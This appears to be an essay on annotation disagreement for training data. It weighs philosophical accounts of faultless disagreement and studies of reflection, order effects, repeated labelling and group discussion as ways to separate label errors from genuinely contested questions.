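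Several philosophers believe in facts of this hidden kind. Timothy Williamson argues in his book *Vagueness* (1994) that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot locate. On his view, a man becomes middle-aged at an exact moment. That moment depends on how people use the phrase, and if they had used it very slightly differently, it would have been earlier or later. Nobody could detect such a small shift, so a person who happened to name the right moment would only be guessing. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that loose everyday speech could fix a boundary so precisely. But Williamson can keep ordinary logic, in which the man either is middle-aged or isn't, while his opponents have to explain what would replace it.

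Ronald Dworkin made a similar claim about law. A hard case is one in which no statute or precedent clearly decides who should win, and competent lawyers disagree. Dworkin held that even in such cases one side almost always has a right to win, because one decision fits and justifies the existing body of law better than the other. He imagined a judge called Hercules with enough time and ability to find that decision. Real judges have no test that would prove they have found it. Dworkin also insisted that being uncertain is different from knowing there is no answer. A lawyer who can't decide between two sides can say that she doesn't know, but she needs a further argument to say that neither side is right, just as she would to say that the plaintiff is.

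Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes, can point to slavery. Educated people defended it for centuries, some after long study of the arguments. Hardly anyone now thinks there was no fact about whether they were wrong.

Kölbel gives a short proof that seems to support the realists on every topic. Suppose Olivia believes that Matisse is better and Felicity believes that he isn't. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Since it is a mistake to believe something untrue, one of them has made a mistake. The proof doesn't depend on the topic being art, so it would work just as well for disagreements about sardines or ice cream.

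Kölbel avoids this conclusion by changing the rule about mistakes. He proposes that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective, and that people with different tastes can have different perspectives. Olivia and Felicity can then both be right. For questions such as how many chairs are in a room, the answer is the same from every perspective, so two people who disagree can't both be right.

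Others accept the proof but try to explain why these disagreements seem faultless. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends the view that in at least some of them, one person believes something false although both have followed the rules for forming beliefs properly. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because a method that leads a fully informed and careful person to a falsehood doesn't look like the right method. A good reply for ordinary facts is that the evidence can be misleading, as when a jury weighs all of it properly and still convicts an innocent man. It is harder to see what could mislead a woman about whether sardines are tasty when she has eaten them all her life.

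Kölbel points out that anyone who believes sardines are tasty should, in normal conditions, be inclined to eat them. Since people's constitutions differ, it would be unreasonable to require them all to hold the same belief. This explains what makes an answer about sardines correct, and it leaves room for two correct answers. It is therefore a better reason than disagreement alone to think that taste has no shared right answer.

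No explanation of this sort is widely accepted for moral questions. Some philosophers think a judgment about the trolley problem is like a judgment about whether sardines taste good, which no fact settles. Others think it is like a judgment about how many chairs are in a room, which a fact does settle. Long disagreement gives some support to the first view, but people also disagreed for a long time about slavery and continental drift, so it proves little unless we can explain what would make an answer right.

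### A weaker claim that may be enough for training

A developer deciding which labels to treat as mistakes may not have to settle whether a right answer exists. It may be enough to know that no available procedure can identify one. Williamson and his opponents would then handle the label "middle-aged" for a man of 38 in the same way, since neither side could justify marking it wrong.

The philosopher Crispin Wright describes a similar situation, which he calls a quandary. People are in a quandary about a claim if they don't know what to say about it, don't know how they might find out, and can give no reason to think there is a way to find out. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it, though most assume it is either true or false. Kölbel objects that this doesn't describe disputes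 about taste, because people have no trouble deciding whether sardines taste good. The objection matters less for labels, because each judge may be sure of her answer while the developer still has no way to check it.

The weaker claim is also easier to support with evidence. A developer can report that three specialists spent a day on a question with the relevant records and that neither side's best arguments persuaded the other, whereas no test can show that there is no fact about a moral question.

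The disadvantage is that such a claim holds only for a particular amount of effort and a particular period in history. A professional with five hours could check many political claims that a volunteer can't settle in six minutes. If developers call every such question contested, they will group disputes about taste with questions that just take more work to answer. A dataset compiled in 1800 would have had to count slavery among the questions that no agreed procedure could settle.

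A developer who makes only the weaker claim also can't tell whether a majority view is evidence of the right answer. Agreement among many independent judges is such evidence if there is a hidden fact and the judges are more often right than wrong about it, but if there is no fact, their agreement shows only which answer is popular.

Judges who hear that a question has no right answer may also stop looking for the mistakes that some of them have made. Kölbel discusses an argument by Huw Price that people bother to debate a disagreement because they assume somebody must be wrong. In the debate they exchange information and catch each other's mistakes. In a community where nobody made this assumption, two people who disagreed could leave it there. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* draws a related conclusion, that learning of a truly faultless disagreement never rationally requires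 either person to change her mind.

Gallie was more hopeful. He thought that people who recognised a dispute as endless might come to see rival views as a lasting source of useful criticism, and argue better as a result. He acknowledged that they might instead give up on persuasion and try to crush their opponents, but replied that people who use reason only when they expect to win outright were never very reasonable. He had no evidence about how often people would react either way, and seems to have been describing how reasonable people should respond.

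The weaker claim is about what people can find out, but under the definition used so far, a question is contested only if no fact settles it. A developer who can establish only the weaker claim should call the questions unresolved, because some may later turn out to have right answers.

### Disagreeing with others and changing one's own mind

Olivia and Felicity might disagree with each other for twenty years while each gives the same answer whether she has five seconds or five hours. Each woman's quick labels would then perfectly predict her considered labels. A question can therefore divide a population evenly even if no one's quick and considered judgments differ.

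A person who changes her answer may be correcting a mistake even if no answer is right for everyone. Let c<sub>u</sub> be the answer that is right for person u by her own standards. This may be "Matisse" for Olivia and "Picasso" for Felicity. If Olivia hurriedly says "Picasso" because she has confused two paintings, then looks again and says "Matisse", she has corrected an error about which answer her own taste supports. Her quick answer f differed from c<sub>u</sub>, and her considered answer s matched it.

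People do treat some changes of taste in this way. Kölbel imagines that on Monday he believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also that he prefers Matisse. On Tuesday he studies more paintings, and by Wednesday he no longer thinks Matisse is better. Looking back, he says that the first belief was false, because Matisse isn't better, but that the second was true, because he did prefer Matisse at the time. If "Matisse is better" meant only "I prefer Matisse", he would have to say that both beliefs were true.

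Someone can also reason her way out of a judgment that suited her. The students who listed reasons before choosing a poster, and were less happy with it some weeks later, may have introduced an error this way. They didn't need to agree on which poster was best for each to be wrong about which one she would enjoy having on her wall.

Whether someone has made a mistake by their own values often depends on an ordinary fact. Suppose a woman supports a rent freeze because she cares most about poor tenants, then changes her mind because she becomes convinced that the freeze would leave fewer homes for them in her city. If she is right about the effect on housing, she has corrected an error by her own standards, even though people who care more about landlords' rights or about keeping neighbourhoods as they are may still disagree with her about what the city should do.

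But not every change of mind reveals what a person valued all along. She may have come to value something new, in which case c<sub>u</sub> has changed and both answers were right when she gave them. Or she may have had no settled preference. A man offered two careers that are on a par may favour law on Monday and philosophy on Tuesday without being wrong on either day. The same may be true of someone who gives different answers on different days about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Chang thinks people in this position can give themselves a reason to favour one option by committing to it. The later answer would then be right for the person because of her commitment, and there would have been nothing for her to discover beforehand.

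A change of judgment can also be reasonable without correcting a mistake. Gallie describes a wavering supporter of one bowling team who watches a brilliant performance by a faster team and changes sides. The performance makes him see more clearly something he already admired in the game. Committed supporters of other teams can recognise that the performance counts in the faster team's favour without being converted. Gallie concludes that the convert had a good reason to change sides, given what he valued and how close he already was to changing, even though no general principle shows that the faster team is best.

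It therefore matters whether a developer wants to predict what Olivia would say or what people in general should say. If the aim is to predict Olivia, her considered answer can be better or worse than her quick one, even on a matter of taste. To find out which, the developer would need evidence about Olivia, such as whether she later regards her first answer as a mistake, rather than evidence that Felicity disagrees with her.

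### Does reflection favour the greater good?

Psychologists have studied how people change their minds about moral dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Someone who approves of the killing gives a utilitarian answer, which favours the greater good. Someone who refuses because killing is wrong gives a deontological answer, based on duties or rights.

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene has argued that the two answers come from different processes. *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition*, a set of lecture slides, quotes him attributing deontological judgments to automatic emotional responses and utilitarian ones to "controlled cognition". If he is right, people would often refuse the sacrifice at first and accept it after more thought.

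Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, tested this in four studies with the two-response design, which asks for a hurried answer and then an unhurried one. In more than 70% of the cases where the final answer favoured the greater good, the first answer had too. Most people who accepted the sacrifice after reflection had therefore not needed reflection to accept it.

An earlier paper, *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017), found signs that deontological reasoners, who refuse the sacrifice, are also intuitively sensitive to utilitarian considerations. Bago and De Neys suggest that people have both a deontological and a utilitarian intuition, and that their answer depends on which is stronger.

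Experiments that compare hurried and unhurried people have given conflicting results. According to the lecture slides, Suter and Hertwig (2011) found more deontological answers when people had at most eight seconds to read the question and respond, but only in dilemmas where the killing was a means of saving the others. Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2020) found the opposite effect. Work by Gawronski and colleagues (2017) may explain some of the confusion. In most dilemmas, a person who refuses to kill also does nothing, so a researcher can't tell whether she objects to the killing or just prefers not to act. Gawronski and colleagues separated these two motives and tested the effect of a mental load instead of a deadline. The load made people more reluctant to act in general, but no more sensitive to moral norms. Time pressure may work the same way.

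Greene revised his position in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), accepting that De Neys has made a compelling case that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks that distinct emotional and rational processes produce conflicting responses, and says the strongest evidence comes from people with brain lesions. His view is compatible with the two-response results, since comparing five deaths with one is a simple calculation that might take very little time.

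More recent work gives little reason to expect reflection to favour the greater good. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. *Bright mind, moral mind?* covers three studies and concludes that intelligence is unrelated to utilitarian judgment in these dilemmas, although many earlier studies had linked such judgments to measures of how much thinking people do.

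We can't tell from any of this whether the dilemmas have a right answer. If everyone changed to the utilitarian answer after an hour's thought, they might have discovered a moral truth, or thinking for that long might have weakened a justified horror of killing. If nobody changed, everyone could still be wrong, like the people who stick with 10 cents for the ball. De Neys's warning against treating slow answers as correct applies whichever answer turns out to be slower.

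Given the results, a developer using moral labels can't assume that a quick refusal was an emotional reaction that more thought would have removed. They also can't assume that someone who quickly favoured the greater good would have needed more time to see why someone might refuse.

### The order of the cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that changing the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order should make no difference to whether an action is right, and philosophers might be expected to give stable considered answers, since many have taught or written about such dilemmas.

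Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to make the effect go away. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two cases about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. One was Switch, in which a person diverts the boxcar onto a track where it will kill one. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever so that a person falls into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

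The researchers told half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds after each case. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

The order of the cases affected ratings of Switch the most. Its average rating was 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, which moved it from the good side of the scale to just inside the bad side. People who had already condemned pushing or dropping someone seem to have rated Switch more harshly to be consistent. As a result, order also affected how many people gave both cases the same rating.

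| Share who rated both cases the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned the order at random, so at least a fifth of people would have answered differently about whether the cases were equivalent if they had read them in the other order. They found no sign that telling people to reflect reduced this effect, or that it was smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. The larger shift among ethics specialists may be due to chance. Reflection did lead people to distinguish the cases more often, with 39% of those told to reflect rating the two the same, compared with 54% of the others.

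The same participants then chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One option would save 200 for certain, and the other offered a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In the first scenario, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as people saved, and 79% did when the same outcomes were described as people dying. Some researchers think the two descriptions don't mean the same thing to readers, who may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in both scenarios. Answers to the second scenario, however, were closer to an even split.

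These experiments weaken the second premise of the argument from persistent disagreement. Two philosophers may disagree about a case partly because they met it after different examples, and neither would notice this by reflecting for another minute. But the experiments don't show that the dilemmas lack right answers. If Switch has a right answer, a philosopher whose verdict depends on the order of the cases must be wrong in one of the two orders. If it has no right answer, the philosopher's rating still isn't a reliable report of a settled personal view.

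But a minute and a half is far less than the years of reflection the argument is about. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would resist these effects, though they say they have yet to find evidence of this. General principles may also be more stable than verdicts on cases. In their 2012 study, order affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In the later study, 59% endorsed it when Switch came first and 62% when Switch came second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

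Some order effects may also be reasonable. A person who reads Push before Switch may notice something about the value of the one life that she would otherwise have missed. But 77% of the philosophers already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, so most of them can't have learned much from the first case.

A small majority of participants treated Switch and Drop differently when they saw Switch first, but 70% treated them alike when they saw Drop first. A developer who collected considered moral labels and showed every judge the cases in the same order would therefore record whichever majority that order produced. Showing half the judges the cases in reverse order would reveal the order effect, but giving them another minute to reflect probably would not.

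## Telling the three kinds apart without an answer key

Schwitzgebel and Cushman could detect the effect of case order without knowing which moral ratings were right. A developer with thousands of quick and considered labels but no answer key needs similar indirect evidence to judge whether a person who changed her answer corrected an error, introduced one, or faced a question with no right answer.

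### Asking again at the same speed

People sometimes change an answer without thinking any harder about it, so a developer first needs to know how often this happens. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to make the same moral choices repeatedly. Each time, participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They learned eight facts about each patient, such as their number of dependent children, the years of life the transplant would add, and their past drinking habits.

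Each session contained 60 choices, and people took part in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make the repeats hard to recognise. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

On average, people departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided.

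Two single answers from the same person will differ even more often than this. Suppose she gives her less common answer a share q of the time, at random. Her two answers differ if only the first is the less common one or only the second is, which has a probability of

$$2q(1-q)$$

This is 11% when q is 6%, and 32% when q is 20%. The true figures would be somewhat lower, because some people are steadier than others. In the 1,000-question example, reflection changed 23% of the answers. On choices as hard as the hardest of these, answering again without extra thought might change about as many.

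Keswani and colleagues don't think all of this inconsistency is random. The experiment did not hold speed constant, and people who took longer tended to be less consistent. The sessions were also days apart, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. They therefore looked for changes in how a person decided, as well as in what she chose. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session to estimate how much weight she gave each fact. If the models from two sessions make the same predictions about new pairs of patients, her priorities have probably stayed the same, even if she changed her answers on particular pairs.

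The researchers split the participants at the median on both measures. They classed 147 people as stable in both answers and models, and 153 as unstable in both. Another 55 gave unstable answers while their models stayed fairly stable, which looks like noise around a fixed set of priorities. The remaining 49 had stable answers and unstable models.

The results for the 153 participants are harder to interpret. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so random slips could make two models of the same person differ even if that person's priorities had not changed. But random slips would not make a model's predictions worse over time. The researchers trained a model on one session from these participants and tested it on later ones. For three of the four training sessions, errors became more frequent the further ahead the model had to predict, so some of these people had probably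 changed how they decided.

People in the groups with stable answers came to rely on fewer facts over the sessions, but Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell why. The participants may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired of reading about eight facts. A developer would want to keep the first change and ignore the second, but both produce the same choices. The team concludes that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

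### Removing noise from a whole dataset

"The Disagreement Deconvolution" (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for removing noise from datasets in which several people have labelled each item. It defines a person's primary label as the one she would give most often if she labelled the same item many times. The method uses questions that the dataset's creators asked twice to estimate the chance that any single label differs from the primary label. Where there are no repeated questions, it uses an approximation based on the overall pattern of labels.

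In the simplest case, there are two possible labels and every slip is independent. If p is the chance of a slip, the share d of repeated questions on which a person's two labels differ is 2p(1 − p), as above. Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

If people contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions, each label has a 10% chance of being a slip.

Gordon and colleagues used the method to find out how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions. Classifiers for toxic online comments had scored as high as 0.95 on a common measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Those scores compared the classifier with one label per comment, which combined several people's views. When the researchers compared decisions with each person's estimated primary label instead, even a classifier that always matched the combined label scored 0.73. Much of the disagreement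 about toxicity was therefore more than noise. The same adjustment made little difference to scores on tasks such as recognising objects in photographs.

A developer could reduce slips in quick labels by having the same person label each item several times, then comparing the majority label with her considered one. If each quick label has a 10% chance of being a slip, the majority of three will differ from her primary label only 2.8% of the time. This requires her to answer afresh each time instead of remembering her earlier answers.

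But a primary label can be wrong. Most participants in the experiment with 50 bat-and-ball variants were wrong throughout, and the deconvolution would treat such a consistent mistake as an opinion. Repetition also gives only a rate of change. If 10% of answers change on a second quick attempt and 23% change after reflection, noise could account for a good part of the change, but the developer can't tell which answers it affected. A person may waver between two equally attractive careers, but also between two answers to a sum she can't do, so wavering doesn't show that a question is contested.

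### Asking people to review their own reasons

When people explain their labels, they and others can check the reasoning later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to build *VARIERR NLI*, a dataset for separating mistakes from legitimate differences of interpretation. Each of its 500 items pairs a short passage with a statement, and all come from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Assuming the passage is true, "entailment" means the statement is true, "contradiction" means it is false, and "neutral" means the passage doesn't settle it.

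Four annotators, three of them master's students in computational linguistics, chose one or more labels for each item and wrote a sentence justifying each choice, producing 1,933 labels with explanations. At least a month after finishing, they reviewed all the explanations for each item, including their own, without seeing who had written them, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

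One passage says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, which are advertising inserts. The statement paired with it is that preprints can cost as much as $5. The four annotators gave the pair three different labels.

| Annotator and label | Reason, in short | Author's later verdict | Verdict of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, neutral | The passage gives only the low end of the price | Upheld | All upheld it |
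| 2, contradiction | The passage mentions 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | Two upheld it, one rejected it |
| 3, neutral | The passage doesn't give a maximum price | Upheld | All upheld it |
| 4, entailment | A piece costs $5 | Rejected | All rejected it |

Annotator 4 seems to have misread the passage and later recognised the mistake. Neutral is the better label, because a price that can be "as low as" 5 cents might also be much higher. Annotator 2's reason for "contradiction" is more persuasive than Annotator 4's, because 5 cents is far from $5. Annotator 2 accepted on review that neutral was better, but two of the other three annotators still thought the reason for "contradiction" made sense, so a vote among those three would have kept the mistake.

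Across the dataset, annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still stands by their explanation. Counting each label once per item, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, which left an average of 1.5 labels per item. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed labels that the annotators who gave them no longer supported, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

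Agreement rose further, to 0.69, when the researchers kept only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators upheld. This second rise is weaker evidence that the rejected labels were mistakes, because removing labels that most annotators reject raises agreement even if those labels were sensible minority readings.

The annotators' verdicts on their own work aren't fully independent either, because they read everyone else's reasons while reviewing their own. Annotator 2 may have noticed the misreading only after seeing annotator 1's explanation. That would still be a correction, but other annotators may have given up a defensible reading because nobody else shared it. A developer could separate these effects by asking people to review their own reasons before showing them anyone else's.

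The first round was also slow, taking each annotator about 26 hours, or three minutes per item, while the review took less than two minutes per item. People may therefore have noticed their mistakes because they came back to the items fresh, rather than because they thought for longer. The 88.6% is also weak evidence of how often people would keep a label they gave in five seconds.

### How much a disowned answer proves

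Suppose a developer asks people who changed their answers whether they now think the quick answer was a mistake. To extend the 1,000-question example with invented figures, suppose they say yes for 80% of the corrected errors, 50% of the introduced errors and 20% of the contested questions.

| Kind of change | Changes | Share disowned | Quick answer disowned | Quick answer not disowned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
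| Corrected error | 140 | 80% | 112 | 28 |
| Introduced error | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Contest | 40 | 20% | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 230 | | 145 | 85 |

The probability that a change corrected an error, given that the person disowned her quick answer, follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{140 \times 0.8}{140 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.5 + 40 \times 0.2} = \frac{112}{145} \approx 77\%$$

The same calculation gives 17% for an introduced error and 6% for a contest. Before asking, the developer would have estimated 61% for a corrected error, 22% for an introduced error and 17% for a contest. Disowning the quick answer is therefore fairly good evidence against a contest, but it hardly changes the probability of an introduced error. When people do not disown the quick answer, the probabilities are 33% for a corrected error, 29% for an introduced error and 38% for a contest, so the developer learns little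 about any single case.

Introduced errors are the hardest to catch because the person now believes the wrong answer. Someone who first says 97 is prime, then makes a mistake in long division and decides it isn't, will sincerely report that her first answer was wrong. She will sound just like someone who really has corrected herself. Asking how confident she is may not help, since the division probably made her more confident.

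Her reasons are more useful than her verdict, because another person can redo the division. Checking reasons works less well when reflection has made a judgment worse by putting it into words. A witness who can no longer recognise a face after describing it may have no faulty step for anyone to find.

A second judge can narrow the search for introduced errors. Suppose one answers the 145 questions on which the first person disowned a quick answer, without seeing what that person said. The second judge sides with the considered answer on 75% of the corrected errors, 40% of the introduced errors and half of the contests, and with the quick answer on the other 47 questions: 28 corrected errors, 15 introduced errors and 4 contests. An expert who checked those 47 would find 15 of the 25 introduced errors, compared with about 8 in 47 picked at random.

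The calculation assumes that a second judge isn't especially likely to repeat the first one's mistake. If the mistake comes from an argument that seems plausible to most people who think about the question, the second judge will often make the same mistake, and the check will find fewer introduced errors.

The result also depends on how common each kind of change was. If 100 of the 230 changes had corrected an error and 90 had introduced one, with the same 40 contests, there would be only a 60% chance that a disowned quick answer marked a corrected error, and a 34% chance that it marked an introduced one. To estimate these numbers, and how often people disown a right answer, a developer would still need a small answer key, a sample of questions with known answers. The key couldn't supply the 20% for contests, because no key can confirm that a question has no answer. The developer would have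 to estimate that figure from questions that almost everyone regards as matters of taste, and hope that people behave the same way on disputed moral questions.

### Letting judges argue

When people discuss a disagreement, they hear reasons they had not thought of, and whether they then agree may indicate what kind of disagreement it was. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 316 Mechanical Turk workers and two kinds of text. In one task, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. In the other, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

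Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. If somebody dropped out, the researchers kept the group as long as the two remaining members disagreed. After two rounds of written discussion, each person chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". Nobody could see the others' final choices beforehand, which gave people less reason to fake agreement. The researchers analysed 308 groups and counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same one of the two original labels.

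The workers also said why they thought people disagreed about a case. Groups were less likely to resolve a case if more of their members blamed a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence in the text, or the case's subjectivity. The estimated odds of resolving a case were about a ninth as high when everyone in the group called it subjective as when nobody did. For fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence, the odds were a little under a quarter as high.

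The workers gave the explanations used in this analysis after the discussion, so a group might have called a case subjective because it had just failed to agree. The explanations therefore don't establish that the workers had recognised which questions were contested. Before any discussion, the workers had also predicted whether others would agree with them. Their predictions were better than chance for the sentences about people and places (61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%) but not for sarcasm, so they weren't good at recognising disputed reviews in advance.

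The researchers expected disagreements about sarcasm to be harder to resolve, since sarcasm has no agreed definition. Workers did disagree more about sarcasm in the reviews at first. But after allowing for the other factors, the researchers estimated that groups were slightly more likely to resolve a disagreement about sarcasm than one about people and places, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

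This result is less strange if sarcasm is partly a matter of fact, since whoever wrote the review usually knew whether they meant it. Some disagreements about sarcasm may therefore be ordinary errors, which a worker can help others correct by pointing out an absurd detail. One participant reported realising on a second reading that the whole review was a joke.

Discussion also made answers more accurate. On 25 sentences with known answers, workers who had discussed the cases scored higher than workers giving their first, independent answers. They also scored higher than two other groups, one that only reconsidered its answers and one that reconsidered them after learning how others had voted. Neither group did detectably better than the first answers, but both were small, with 24 and 26 people. The researchers left "irresolvable" answers out of the accuracy scores, so the gain applies only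 to people who were willing to choose a label.

### "They came to agree, so it was an error"

When a discussion ends in agreement, it is risky for a developer to conclude that whoever changed sides had been wrong, because bad arguments also persuade people. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) showed workers an argument against their answer and let them reconsider. In an early version of the system, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after seeing a bad argument as switched to one after seeing a good argument.

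A later experiment compared arguments written by other workers with arguments written by the researchers. People changed their answers 20% of the time after reading a worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading a researcher's, but the proportion of changes that led to the right answer was about the same in both groups.

People can also agree on a wrong answer without discussion. Drapeau and colleagues used 20 difficult sentences about whether someone had lived in a place. The rules were unintuitive, since a person who works in a city doesn't count as living there, but a national politician counts as living in the country they serve. When workers voted independently, the result settled after three or four votes, with the majority right only 58% of the time.

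Argument still helped overall. Workers who only gave an answer were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% for workers who also justified their answers and read a counterargument. Some of the gain came from writing the justification, since accuracy was already 66% before workers saw the counterargument. The full system, which selected workers whose written explanations were more complex, reached 84%.

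Live conversation seems to work even better. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) paired workers who had given different answers and let them argue by text message. Accuracy on the task about where people had lived rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 when workers only read one counterargument. In Codenames, a word-association game, it rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The researchers had trained the workers in the rules and rewritten the instructions so that people could easily cite them. Agreement after an argument can therefore be strong evidence of the right answer when the judges are trained and the rules are clear.

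Without such rules, agreement proves much less. Friends who disagree about where to have dinner usually end up at the same restaurant, but that doesn't mean some of them were mistaken. A group discussing whether a comment is rude may likewise settle on an answer because one member cares more or the others want to finish.

Several separate discussions of the same case would give better evidence. If groups all end up at "rude", whichever label their majority favored at the start, the comment or the arguments probably persuaded them. If each group ends up where its majority began, the agreement reflects who happened to be in it. In the study of sarcasm, groups split two to one were about as likely to adopt the majority's label as they were to adopt the minority's or stay divided, so they didn't simply follow the majority. Even consistent results across groups would not rule out an argument that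 misleads everyone.

### "They still disagree, so there is no fact"

There are philosophical objections to the opposite shortcut, which is to treat a disagreement that survives discussion as a sign that the question has no right answer. The experiments also give practical reasons to distrust it.

Schaekermann and colleagues found that the odds of resolving a case were about half as high in groups of three as in groups of two, partly because three people have to agree instead of two. But whether a person lived in Modena doesn't depend on how many people discuss it. Groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount were also less likely to reach agreement than groups in which one person did most of the writing. A developer who classified questions by whether a group had resolved them would partly be recording the group's size and how evenly its members contributed.

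The sentences about people and places are a counterexample. The task came with a definition, and official guidelines had supplied answers for 25 of the 40 sentences, yet groups resolved these disagreements no more reliably than disagreements about sarcasm. Some workers probably misapplied the definition and could not persuade each other. When groups agreed, they were less likely to be right if more of their members thought the case needed expertise. An expert on the subject might have settled cases that another hour of discussion between the same people would not.

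A developer should therefore respond to lasting disagreement by checking whether a fact, a rule or an expert is missing. A contested question becomes the more plausible explanation only when supplying all of these makes no difference, and even then "unresolved" is the safer label.

### Measuring ambiguity and disagreement separately

Two groups can give the same spread of answers, one because each person is unsure and the other because people are certain of different answers. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separate these cases by asking people for a range instead of a single rating. For example, someone rating a comment's toxicity marks the lowest and highest ratings she would accept.

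Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. If person i marks a range from l<sub>i</sub> to u<sub>i</sub> on a scale from 0 to 1, and n people rate the item, it equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-l_i)$$

Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap. Wide ranges overlap easily by chance, so the measure subtracts the overlap expected by chance. Suppose Ann accepts ratings from 0.2 to 0.4 and Ben accepts ratings from 0.3 to 0.5. Half of each range lies inside the other, while a randomly placed range of that width would cover, on average, about 0.2 of the other. Their agreement score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If Ben had chosen 0.7 to 0.9 instead, the ranges would not overlap and the score would be 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. Ambiguity is 0.2 in both cases because every range is 0.2 wide.

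The two problems call for different treatments. For ambiguous items, Chen and Zhang supplied context, such as the comment that a possibly toxic reply was responding to. For items with high disagreement, they had people discuss the item and write a guideline for later judges. They tested both treatments on 50 comments and on 50 word pairs rated for similarity.

| Treatment and target | Word similarity | Toxicity |
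|---|---|---|
| Context, for the most ambiguous 10% of items | Ambiguity fell by 21.4% | Ambiguity fell by 25.7% |
| Guidelines from discussion, for the 10% with most disagreement | Disagreement fell by 22.2% | Disagreement fell by 11.2% |

Ten per cent of 50 items is only five. Items with extreme scores also tend to look less extreme when new people rate them, so some improvement would have occurred without any treatment. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the treatment aimed at the other problem produced no significant reduction on the same items. When Chen and Zhang simulated giving each item the treatment it seemed to need, average ambiguity and disagreement over all 50 items fell in both tasks, but the drops were not statistically significant.

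When sorting changed answers, how people respond to a remedy such as added context may be more informative than their original scores. If people agree once they can see the parent comment, they were probably missing information, and the question may well have a right answer when that comment is included. If they all understand the situation and still choose narrow ranges that are far apart, they may be applying different standards.

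Agreement after a new guideline is harder to interpret. One group discussing word similarity proposed that opposites such as light and dark should count as similar. A judge who later rates them as very different has broken this rule, but there was no standard of correctness before the rule existed, so a developer should not use it to classify earlier answers as errors.

The method can't detect a confident error that everyone shares. If five people are all sure that the ball costs 10 cents, their ranges are narrow and identical, so both scores are as low as they can be. Chen and Zhang designed the method for uncertainty that does not come from mistakes and intended developers to use it alongside ordinary checks for errors. It is therefore more useful for finding questions that may be contested than for deciding whether reflection corrected or introduced an error.

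### Using language models to find the mistakes

All of these methods take people's time, so researchers have tried to automate the search for wrong labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how well each explanation supported its label. Of the 100 labels it rated most suspect, the annotators themselves later judged 46 to be errors. A random 100 would have included about 15 errors, and the 100 ranked most suspect by the other annotators' verdicts included 47. GPT-4 was a leading model in 2024 but is now several generations old, so these scores are not a guide to current models.

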